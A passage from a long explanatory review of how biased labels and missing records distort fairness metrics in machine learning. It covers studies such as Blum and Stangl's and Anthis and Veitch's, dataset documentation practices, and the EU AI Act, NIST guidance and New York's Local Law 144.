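The choice of label made a large difference. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to leave clearer traces on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 among the untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, in which the ECG can be normal, scored 0.310. Among the untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of that model's scores had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

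In a simulation, weighting patients by their ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weighting them by their true chance of being tested did, but that required the information that had prompted the tests. Cardiac events are an imperfect check because they have other causes and not every missed blockage leads to one. However, the three models also ranked patients backwards for death within 30 days. Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but if doctors needed stronger grounds to test members of one group, the same mechanism could make a model less reliable for that group.

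### Lenders that learn from their own decisions

A lender that keeps retraining its model also chooses its future labels. One remedy is to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid and to include those predictions in the fairness calculation. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in the predictions distort it. If r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average error in its predictions for those people, then for the difference between the groups' repayment rates

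measured gap = true gap + r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B

The bank in the earlier example rejects 50% of A and 80% of B. If its predictions overstate repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, its estimate is 5 points too high for A and 8 points too high for B. The comparison between the groups is off by 3 points even though the predictions are equally inaccurate for both.

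Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rises by one when a borrower repays, falls by one after a default and stays the same after a rejection. They tested four existing algorithms, three of which were designed to limit the gap in true positive rates but could measure it only among accepted applicants. All four produced true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. Another algorithm, with access to every label, had a gap of 0.05. The researchers' own algorithm predicts the missing labels, and its objective discourages rejecting people unlike anyone it has accepted. It kept the gap to 0.05 or less, but earned about 23% less than an algorithm that only maximized profit.

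The method did less well in a simulation of admissions to a school programme, where no algorithm reached the target of 0.05. It also requires the lender to have accepted some applicants of every kind it rejects. Some of the resulting loans will fail, which harms the borrowers as well as the lender.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the right answer

Missing records and wrong labels can occur together. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint could make a model trained on such data more accurate. A constraint usually lowers accuracy on the training data, but if those data are wrong, it may keep the model from reproducing their flaws.

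In their model, the records of group A are sound and those of group B are not. The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share of each, which they call η. Two processes then corrupt B's records:

- Under-representation: a qualified person's record stays in the data with probability β_POS, and an unqualified person's with probability β_NEG.
- Label bias: someone marks each remaining qualified person "unqualified" with probability ν.

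In an example with 900 people from group A and 300 from group B, half of each group have strong applications. Of the people with strong applications, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak ones, so the best rule is to accept everyone with a strong application. If no records are missing but half of B's qualified people are wrongly labeled unqualified, a model trained without constraints will reject all of B. This is because 120 of the 150 people in B with strong applications are qualified, but only 60 are labeled qualified, so most of the 150 appear unqualified.

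| Rule | True positive rate by recorded labels, A / B | Errors by recorded labels | Errors by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applications from A, reject all of B | 80% / 0% | 255 | 330 |
| Accept strong applications from both | 80% / 80% | 285 | 240 |
| Reject everyone | 0% / 0% | 525 | 600 |
| Accept everyone | 100% / 100% | 675 | 600 |

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, excludes the first row. Of the remaining rules, accepting strong applications from both groups makes the fewest errors by the recorded labels, so training picks it. It is also the rule with the fewest errors by the true labels.

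Blum and Stangl proved that this works whenever two conditions hold. With r as B's share of the population, they are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone looks worse on the biased data than the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the example, the two left sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold for any amount of missing data or mislabelling short of total. A small group B helps because a rule that is wrong for B must also be wrong for A, and A's many sound records then add heavily to the rule's measured error.

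Equal opportunity succeeds because the faults affect B's qualified people at random. They remove the same fraction of qualified people with strong applications as with weak ones, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. By the recorded labels, the best rule in the example has a false positive rate of 20% for A and 40% for B, so a developer who insisted on equalized odds would discard it.

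Demographic parity fails when records are missing. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are qualified, and a perfect rule accepts exactly those people. If half of B's qualified people are missing from the data, the rule accepts only a third of the remaining people in B but half of those in A, which violates parity.

Reweighing can correct either fault alone by giving B's positive examples extra weight until their share matches A's, but it can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, which in B means 200 of 800 people. If two-thirds of B's unqualified people are missing and half of its qualified people are wrongly labeled negative, 400 people remain, of whom 100 have a positive label. The positive share is still a quarter, the same as A's, so reweighing changes nothing. But because half of B's qualified people have negative labels, a model that rejects all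 of them appears as accurate as one that accepts all of them.

Blum and Stangl's result depends on strong assumptions, including unlimited data and equal shares of qualified people in both groups. They conceded that equal shares may not be realistic everywhere, though they pointed to crimes for which groups have similar offending rates but very different arrest rates. The mislabelling must also be random. Equal opportunity would not help the qualified applicants whom loan officers mislabelled by ignoring their informal income, because a model can learn to recognise and reject people with that kind of income.

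*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the theorem to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate model on the unbiased data is already fair and meets a robustness condition. The extension does not cover cases where that model is unfair. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest change to the data that makes the best model satisfy equal opportunity, whatever weights a user assigns to each kind of error.

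For a test score that follows a bell curve, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people must be the same in both groups, which reweighing achieves. The gap between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people, measured in standard deviations, must also be the same in both groups, as must the ratio of the two standard deviations. Reweighing changes neither of these. If the test separates qualified from unqualified people less clearly in one group, the best model will still miss more of that group's qualified people, however the developer weights the examples.

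### Which metric fits which fault

Blum and Stangl's results already suggest that the right metric depends on what went wrong with the data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, made this into a general rule. They started from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a model would have made the same prediction if the person had belonged to a different group:

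f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

Here X(a) stands for the features a person would have as a member of group a. Nobody can observe both sets of features for one person, so developers cannot test this condition directly. Anthis and Veitch showed that developers can check a group metric instead if they know how the data were produced.

They describe the data-generating process with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A counterfactually fair model can use only the features that group membership does not affect, called "unaffected features" below. The three graphs look like this:

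- Measurement error: an arrow runs from the unaffected features to the true outcome, and another from the true outcome to the recorded label. A further arrow runs from group to the recorded label. In their example, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits it.
- Selection on the label: the unaffected features and the label are linked, and either may cause the other. Arrows run from the label and from group to selection into the dataset. People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, for instance, and so are wealthier people.
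- Selection on predictors: an arrow runs from the unaffected features to the label. Arrows also run from those features and from group to selection. A bank may have data only on people who became its customers, and that may depend on their finances and their group.

In the measurement-error graph, the unaffected features are independent of group, so a model that uses only them gives positive predictions to the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. When selection into the data depends on the label, group and features become associated, but not among people with the same label, which gives equalized odds. When selection depends on the predictors, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in either group, which gives calibration.

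Invented figures make the pattern visible. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. A model flags everyone with a positive test. The test is positive for 180 of the ill people and 80 of the healthy ones in each group, so the model treats the groups alike. The records of A are complete and correct, while those of B have one of three faults:

- Measurement error: half of B's ill people have a label that describes them as healthy.
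- Selection on the label: three-quarters of B's healthy people are missing.
- Selection on predictors: half of B's people with a negative test are missing.

| Data | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete and correct | 26% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| B, measurement error | **26%** | 90% | 19% | 35% |
| B, selection on the label | 50% | **90%** | **10%** | 90% |
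| B, selection on predictors | 41% | 95% | 18% | **69%** |

The bold figures are for the metric (demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration) that Anthis and Veitch match to each fault. An auditor who relied on either of the other two would call a fair model biased. If half of B's ill people have the wrong label and three-quarters of its healthy people are also missing, the model flags 50% of B, with a false positive rate of 37% and a precision of 45%. Only the true positive rate still matches A's, which is why equal opportunity works in Blum and Stangl's combined model.

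Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult dataset, adding an artificial protected attribute and then introducing each fault in turn. For each person, their fair model averaged the predictions that an ordinary model made with the person assigned to each group. In each case, the metric that the theory predicts will be equal across groups differed by at most 0.004, while other metrics differed by up to 0.82.

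The fair model could also be more accurate on data without the fault. With measurement error, it was right for 82.0% of people on such data, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary model, although the ordinary model was ahead by 82.8% to 77.0% when judged by the faulty labels. With selection on predictors, the two were equally accurate.

Anthis and Veitch's rule applies only when the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that group membership does not affect the true outcome. It therefore does not cover cases like the one Green and Hu described, in which segregation and poor public services lead to more reoffending.

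### How much error a metric can stand

A developer who doubts that any one graph is right can ask how wrong the data would have to be to change a conclusion. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a general tool for this kind of sensitivity analysis. The user draws a causal graph of the suspected fault and sets a limit on its size, such as at most 5% of labels being wrong. The software then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness metric that are consistent with the data and the limit.

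Even a small share of wrong labels can make a measured true positive rate misleading. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a positive label and the model selects 80 of them, so the measured rate is 80%. If up to 50 of the 1,000 labels may be wrong, all 50 could belong to qualified people whom the model rejected, which would make the actual rate 80 / 150, or 53%. If instead the 20 rejected people with positive labels are unqualified, the actual rate is 100%.

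Fawkes and colleagues examined popular fairness datasets for three faults. They found label faults in 69% of the datasets, selection bias in 85%, and outcomes influenced by the organisation's other policies, also in 85%. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

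They then trained models to satisfy different metrics on 14 datasets. If up to 5% of the labels in Adult were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, a model trained for equalized odds could have had the largest gap mathematically possible. This is a worst case and does not measure how likely such a gap is. Demographic parity, which does not use labels, was the most robust metric, and predictive parity, which compares precision, was the most fragile.

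The results also depended on the assumptions. For a model trained on COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues first allowed the chance that a reoffence went unrecorded to depend on a person's features. When they assumed that it did not, only one value of the false negative rate was consistent with the data. Blum and Stangl's theorem uses the same assumption of random errors. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security" and advise analysts to begin with as few as possible, so that they can see which ones the result depends on.

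### Comparing the faults on real datasets

The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, which showed how label bias widens gaps in true positive rates, also compared it with under-representation in eight tests on seven datasets. Label bias did more harm on these datasets. Removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data significantly widened the gap in two tests and narrowed it in one. Switching all the group's positive labels to negative significantly widened the gap in six tests, and switching a fifth of them did so in four.

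Ceccon and colleagues concluded that when labels are even weakly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin. With a fifth of positive labels switched, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tests, but in five of those six the difference was less than one standard deviation. The original labels they tested against may also be biased.

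From these experiments they developed a "data bias profile" that developers can compute without outside data. It has three parts:

- The difference between the groups' shares of the dataset.
- The difference in how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, as a sign of label bias.
- The accuracy with which a model can predict the protected attribute from the other features, which measures the strength of proxies.

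Proxy strength, measured by AUC, was 0.93 for sex in the Adult dataset and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS dataset. Label bias had no significant effect in COMPAS. The sign of label bias is harder to interpret, because a group with short credit histories may be harder to predict even when every label is correct, and the profile does not distinguish this from mislabelling.

A model can also perform differently across groups when the data have no faults. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed that even the best possible model will usually do so when the groups differ. Yet developers often compute a model's performance separately for each group and treat a difference as evidence of unfairness.

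Suppose a model is right for 95% of low-risk patients and 70% of high-risk patients in both groups. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B are low-risk, the model is right for 90% of A and 82.5% of B. Pfohl and colleagues propose a check that reweights the whole population to match each group's mix of features. Here the difference would disappear, because the mix of patients explains all of it.

They tried the check on US census data. Differences in recorded features explained more of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for predictions of income than for predictions of public health insurance. For insurance, knowing someone's group improved predictions for nearly every group, so the other features did not capture everything that mattered.

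A very poor model that ignores group membership can pass this check, because it may perform equally badly across groups for people with the same features. Selection bias can also invalidate the check unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

### Assumptions that the data cannot check

Each of these methods replaces the assumption that the records are sound with another assumption, which analysts often cannot test using the same records. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge this. No calculation on their data can confirm that doctors chose whom to test based only on recorded features, or that the same features predict the outcome equally well at the new hospital. Analysts can, however, partly check whether every kind of patient had some chance of being tested.

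An auditor who computes a true positive rate directly from the file assumes that the labels are right and nobody relevant is missing. In Blum and Stangl's notation, that means ν = 0 and β_POS = β_NEG = 1. The mathematics doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, but writing them down lets other people dispute them and lets the auditor test how much the answer depends on them.

New data can settle some of these disputes. The bank in the first example could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 800 it rejected in group B. If 50 of them repaid, between about 40% and 60% of all the rejected applicants would probably have repaid. The repayment rate for the whole group would then lie between about 50% and 66%, instead of between 18% and 98%. Reanalyzing the old records could not narrow the range that much without an assumption about the rejected applicants.

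### Whether race or sex can be a variable

A different objection would remain even if the data were perfect. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubted that race or sex can be a variable in a causal graph. An arrow from sex to occupation treats the two as separate things, one of which acts on the other. But if part of being a woman in a given society is being expected to do certain kinds of work, it is unclear what it would mean to change someone's sex while holding those expectations fixed.

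Anthis and Veitch illustrate a related problem with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant whom a court rates high-risk. To ask how the court would have rated him if he were White, one must decide what else about his life would differ. He might have had White parents but grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood, or his family might have lived somewhere else for generations. His education, work history and arrest record would differ between these versions, and so perhaps would his score.

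They do not try to resolve this ambiguity, and offer their results to researchers willing to commit to a particular graph. They also point out that American courts already reason this way. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court used a "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have been the same without the factor in question. That explains why lawyers want an answer to the question about Bob, but it does not make the question clearer.

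Researchers can avoid the problem by studying something they can change. For example, they can send employers identical résumés under different names and compare the responses. This measures how employers react to a sign of race or sex, which is narrower than measuring how race or sex has shaped an applicant's life.

Pfohl and colleagues avoid the claim in another way, by not treating group membership as a direct cause of the features or the outcome. Where the groups differ, their graphs use a two-headed arrow to represent an unmeasured factor that is distributed differently across the groups. They can still work out which metrics should differ and why, but they cannot use these graphs to determine what would have happened to Bob if he were White.

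The objection therefore applies most strongly to counterfactual fairness. The bounds for the bank's rejected applicants and Blum and Stangl's theorem require no claim about what race or sex causes. Both concern how lenders and labellers treated people they placed in one group or the other, which a researcher can investigate by lending to some of the rejected applicants or relabelling a sample of the records.

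## 2018 to 2026: documenting data collection, first by choice and then by law

A researcher who wants to relabel a sample of old records has to know who labelled them, from what information and by what rules. In 2018 machine learning had no standard way to document this, so several groups of researchers proposed forms for it. The forms were voluntary, but European law now requires similar documentation.

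### Datasheets, data statements and archives

Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from the electronics industry, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet that lists its test results and recommended uses. Their version is a list of several dozen questions for the people who create a dataset:

- Motivation: who created the dataset, for what task, and who paid for it?
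- Composition: what does each row represent, is it part of a larger set, and what is missing?
- Collection: how did the creators obtain each value, who did the work and for what pay, and did the people described know about it?
- Preparation: how did the creators clean and label the data, and did they keep the raw version?
- Use, distribution and maintenance: what should nobody use the data for, who may have them, and who corrects mistakes?

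Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because a datasheet is partly meant to make a dataset's creators think about their choices.

A datasheet can contain only what its creators know. A datasheet for the COMPAS file would presumably have stated ProPublica's two-year rule, but someone would still have had to plot the dates, as Barenstein did, to find that the file did not follow it.

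Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, co-author of the 1996 classification of bias, designed a form for documenting language datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). The form covers why the creators chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts contain, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. It also covers the backgrounds of the speakers and of the annotators, the people who label the texts. Annotators who do not know a dialect may mark harmless phrases in it as offensive, and a description of the speakers alone would not reveal that risk. Bender and Friedman wanted a full statement to accompany the dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words to appear in every later paper that uses it.

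Both forms describe a dataset that someone has already decided to build. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru examined the earlier decision about what to collect. Machine-learning researchers often take whatever they can gather in bulk, while an archive typically works from a mission statement and a written collection policy. Outsiders can compare the collection with the policy to see who is missing. Jo and Gebru also pointed to community archives, in which people decide how to represent their own group, and to consortia that share the cost of collecting. But archives have left people out too, and choosing material by hand is slow and expensive.

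### Whether a label measures its target

A datasheet can be complete even when the labels it describes are poor measurements. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed a way to judge labels, drawn from the quantitative social sciences. Social scientists use the term "constructs" for qualities that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and risk of reoffending. Researchers infer these from things they can observe, using a set of assumptions called a measurement model. Jacobs and Wallach wanted developers to state those assumptions and test them by checking whether repeated measurements agree (reliability) and whether they capture the intended construct (validity).

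Barocas and Selbst described an employer who wants to find "good" applicants. Such an employer might label past staff "good employee" if their manager gave them 4 or 5 out of 5 in their last annual rating.

| Test | Question about the rating | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Would the manager give the same rating a month later? | Many ratings change although the work has not |
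| Face validity | Does the rating look plausible to people who know the job? | Colleagues are baffled by who scores well |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything the company means by "good"? | Managers count sales and ignore the training of new staff |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of good work? | People who do best on an anonymous work test get average ratings |
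| Discriminant validity | Is it unrelated to things that should not matter? | Ratings depend on who shares the manager's hobbies |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict later results that good work should affect? | Projects led by highly rated staff fail as often as others |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what is already known about the job? | Ratings do not rise with experience in a job that takes years to learn |
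| Consequential validity | What happens when the company hires by it? | Managers inflate ratings to protect their teams |

A label can be reliable without being valid. Suppose 60 good employees work in the office and 60 work from home. Two managers rate all of them separately and agree on every case, labeling 54 of the office workers and 30 of the home workers as good. They miss 10% of the good office workers and 50% of the good home workers. If 30% of the company's good male employees and 60% of its good female employees work from home, the managers miss 22% of the good men and 34% of the good women, which is label bias even though neither manager considered anyone's sex.

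The company could instead define a good employee as one who stays for two years. Payroll files record this almost perfectly, but good employees also leave because of harassment or a better offer. The company can use Jacobs and Wallach's tests to compare such definitions, but it still has to decide what it ought to value. Jacobs and Wallach also treated fairness as a contested construct, so a developer who picks a fairness metric has to defend that choice as a measurement too. The Fairlearn toolkit project has adopted their vocabulary, and its guide *Fairness in Machine Learning* suggests using it to test the assumptions behind a target variable before training.

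The convergent test requires a second, better measurement for at least some people. Hospitals can check the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, against a test of arterial blood. Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Data (in)equities in data science*, use the device to show how to trace a gap in patients' health to its source. They cite a study that compared the two measurements in more than 10,000 patients. At the same oximeter reading, Black patients had on average 2% less oxygen in their blood than white patients.

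Suppose a hospital finds that its Black patients do worse than its white patients. Rountree and colleagues suggest checking first whether staff give the same treatment to Black and white patients with the same oximeter reading, and then whether the readings are equally accurate for both groups. If staff give oxygen to everyone below a fixed reading and to nobody else, the hospital will pass the first check. Its Black patients will still go without oxygen more often when they need it, because the oximeter overestimates their blood oxygen more often, and the hospital can discover this only by comparing the readings with blood tests.

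Rountree and colleagues built an artificial dataset with both faults. Faulty readings alone left 24% of Black patients with dangerously low oxygen untreated, compared with 7% of white patients. When staff were also less willing to treat Black patients at a given reading, 13.4% of Black patients and 5.9% of white patients ended up on a ventilator. Accurate readings would have reduced those figures to 8.4% and 5.8%, removing about two-thirds of the gap. The rest comes from the staff's decisions. These figures depend on the invented data, but they show why it matters to separate the two faults before paying to fix either.

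### Total error, from surveys to training data

Survey researchers have worked on such problems for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that survey methods could improve training data, since few machine-learning researchers have training in data collection. Schenk, Kern and Buskirk (2025) apply two survey-research frameworks, Total Survey Error and its generalisation Total Data Quality, to unfair models in *Fares on Fairness*. Both frameworks separate errors of representation, which concern who is in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern the recorded values.

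Each side includes several kinds of error. Coverage errors arise when the list researchers sample from leaves out part of the population or includes people outside it. Sampling errors come from studying only some of the people on the list, and nonresponse errors from differences between those who answer and those who do not. *The KODAQS Toolbox*, a guide from the German social science institute GESIS, adds that attempts to correct for missing people can introduce errors of their own. On the measurement side, it distinguishes between questions that fail to capture the concept, answers that differ from the truth, and mistakes in cleaning or coding the data.

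The "good employee" label shows what the division adds. Suppose a company has hired 400 women, of whom 240, or 60%, do good work.

| Stage | Women in the data | Counted as good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Staff database omits 100 agency workers, 60 of them good (coverage) | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 60 leave before their first review, 48 of them good (nonresponse) | 240 | 132 | 55% |
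| Managers give a quarter of the remaining good women a low rating (measurement) | 240 | 99 | 41% |

Omitting the agency workers removes the most people but does not change the share, because they were as good as the rest. For the early leavers, the standard formula is

error = share missing × (average of those who remain − average of those missing)

or 20% × (55% − 80%), which is −5 percentage points. The low ratings take off another 14 points. A company with a limited budget should therefore re-examine the ratings before it looks for the agency workers' files.

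A real company, unlike the one in this example, would have to find out how good the missing women were, perhaps by contacting a sample of those who left. Surveys also start with a defined population, whereas much training data is a by-product of some other activity and has no population list to compare it with. Puts et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, propose a "Total Machine Learning Error" model for national statistical offices and acknowledge that the adaptation is difficult and unfinished. Schenk and colleagues call their article a thought piece, meant to introduce fairness researchers to the two frameworks. The article provides an organised list of places to look for problems, which is so far weaker evidence than a test showing that developers who use the list build fairer models.

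### Looking for hazards in the process itself

All of these procedures start from a dataset or a plan for one, whereas *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) starts from the organisation. It adapts a method that safety engineers use to find dangerous conditions before an accident happens. Analysts diagram the whole process, including people, rules and software, and examine each step for ways it could treat someone unfairly. They rate each hazard by impact, from none to critical, and likelihood, from rare to systemic. For example, a hazard with moderate impact that is likely to occur counts as a medium-high risk. They then propose a change to the process for each hazard. If a distinction is justified, such as one based on a skill the job requires, they record it and leave it alone.

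Broccia and colleagues tried the method on hiring at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a school of a Swiss public university with about 150. They interviewed the manufacturer's head of human resources and two specialists at the school, drew a diagram of each process and had the interviewees correct it. Two analysts then marked the hazards separately and merged their lists. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in the process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%.

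Many of these hazards would corrupt a dataset of past hiring decisions, and a developer who received only the final decisions would not see them. At both organisations, reviewers might favour people with familiar backgrounds, or judge applicants differently late in a long session. The school graded applications A, B or C without fully standard criteria, and sometimes appointed student assistants without advertising the job. If staff write interview questions with a language model, applicants who practise with the same model may have an advantage.

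The proposed remedies were mostly organisational, such as independent review of job descriptions or written individual assessments before a committee meets. The interviewees rejected some of the claims and remedies. The school disputed the claim that nobody oversees its hiring, because one of the two specialists already controls approvals for professorships. The manufacturer's head of human resources called the risk of judging people by the layout of their CVs "super realistic" but refused to require a standard form, which she thought too impersonal for the company.

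The results depend heavily on who applies the method. Working separately, one analyst found 9 of the 15 hazards listed for the manufacturer and the other found 13, but only 7 were found by both. If every hazard were equally easy to spot and the analysts worked independently, these counts would imply about 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 17 hazards in all, two more than they listed. At the school, both analysts found only 6 of the 14 listed hazards, and the specialists named one that was missing from the list, informal arrangements that bypass the official process. Broccia and colleagues have not tested whether the risk ratings are reliable. They asked three practitioners for opinions but did not measure any change in who gets hired.

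### Who completes the forms, and what changes

The largest study of how fully people complete dataset documentation, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), examined 7,433 descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models that offers a template for describing them. Every recommended section had content for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Creators wrote most about what the data contain and how they are organised, and least about social impact, biases and limitations. The popular datasets may be better documented because careful teams make them, so the study does not show that documentation attracts users.

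It is harder to establish whether a form changes decisions. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd (2021) asked 23 participants to think aloud while solving a problem with a deliberately problematic dataset. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the group was small, the flaws were planted, and noticing a problem in an experiment is easier than delaying a product because of one. Practitioners also complain that data work earns little recognition.

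Ceccon and colleagues note that most documentation frameworks are qualitative, which makes it hard to compare datasets or set a limit. Their data bias profiles are an attempt to add numerical measures.

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Milagros Miceli, Posada and Yang argued that the word "bias" suggests a flaw in the data or in the person who labelled them. Many annotators work for outsourcing companies and follow a client's instructions about which categories exist. If the client's list offers only "male" and "female", even a careful worker will label every face one or the other. Retraining the worker would not change this, because the client chose the categories. Miceli and colleagues therefore want documentation to cover who set the categories, who could question them, and the pay and working conditions of the people who applied them.

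*Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022) draws on 33 interviews and five design workshops that Miceli and colleagues held over two and a half years with data workers and others at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria. The researchers concluded that documentation should follow the production process and meet the workers' own needs, instead of describing only the finished dataset. A record of instructions and the questions workers asked about them could show where a category didn't fit the data. It would also help an auditor decide whether to relabel the data or change the instructions, which a list of annotators' demographics cannot do. The obstacle is that the client usually pays for the documentation and controls what goes into it.

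### What the EU AI Act requires

A law can require documentation from companies that would not choose to produce it. The EU's AI Act (2024) classes certain uses as high-risk, including many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. Its rules on data are in Article 10, whose current text the European Commission publishes on its *Article 10* page. The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its training, validation and testing data, and its practices must cover:

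- design choices, how the data were collected and where they came from, and the original purpose of collecting any personal data;
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning;
- assumptions, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- whether enough suitable data are available, and any gaps that stand in the way of compliance;
- biases that are likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, along with measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

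The clause on assumptions legally requires developers to answer Jacobs and Wallach's question. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, would have to state that it treats a manager's rating as a measure of good work. The clause on biases gives special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as happens with police patrols and loans. An annex on technical documentation uses the word "datasheets" and covers where the data came from, how the developer selected them and how people labelled them. This documentation is for regulators, so applicants rejected by the tool have no general right to read it.

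Article 10 also requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places where the system will operate. According to the Commission's summary, the data must be "free of errors", but the law requires this only "to the best extent possible". Neither specifies a test of validity, a fairness metric or an acceptable error rate. Ceccon and colleagues point out that this flexibility leaves developers unsure how much work on bias is enough. A company could document a weak assumption about its labels and argue that it had complied.

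Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. Lawmakers gave this delay as their main reason for using the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk rules. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
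| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists these delays as 16 and 12 months. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool trained on poorly documented ratings could therefore stay on the market after December 2027.

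### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A developer cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

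The European Commission had proposed to allow this wherever it was "necessary". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers restored the original Act's stricter test, "strictly necessary". The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, limit access to them, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Each condition protects privacy, but some make auditing harder. An outside auditor may not be able to receive the data, and a company that has deleted them may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

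Article 4a allows the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. It already applies, so developers of high-risk systems can start testing before their obligations begin.

The new permission solves only part of the problem, because a company can know every employee's ethnicity and still not know whether managers' ratings are prejudiced. To find out, it has to apply the clause on assumptions and test the ratings against other evidence.

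### NIST's guidance and New York's ratios

In March 2022, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270). It distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions; human bias, which comes from how people think and decide; and statistical and computational bias, which arises in data and models. In hiring, a company that recruits mainly through its employees' friends has a systemic bias, a recruiter who trusts a score too much has a human bias, and a model trained on too few older applicants has a statistical bias.

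NIST argued that work on AI bias had concentrated on statistical bias and neglected systemic and human bias. Its publication is guidance that employers don't have to follow. Federal support for such work has also weakened. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a separate NIST document.

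New York City's Local Law 144 is binding but much narrower. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a requirement that employers use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate, as in the federal four-fifths guideline. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 for Black women and keep using the tool.

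Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median, which can miss large differences near the top. Suppose two groups of equal size apply, and 52% of one and 48% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it could interview 13% of one group and 7% of the other, a ratio of 0.54.

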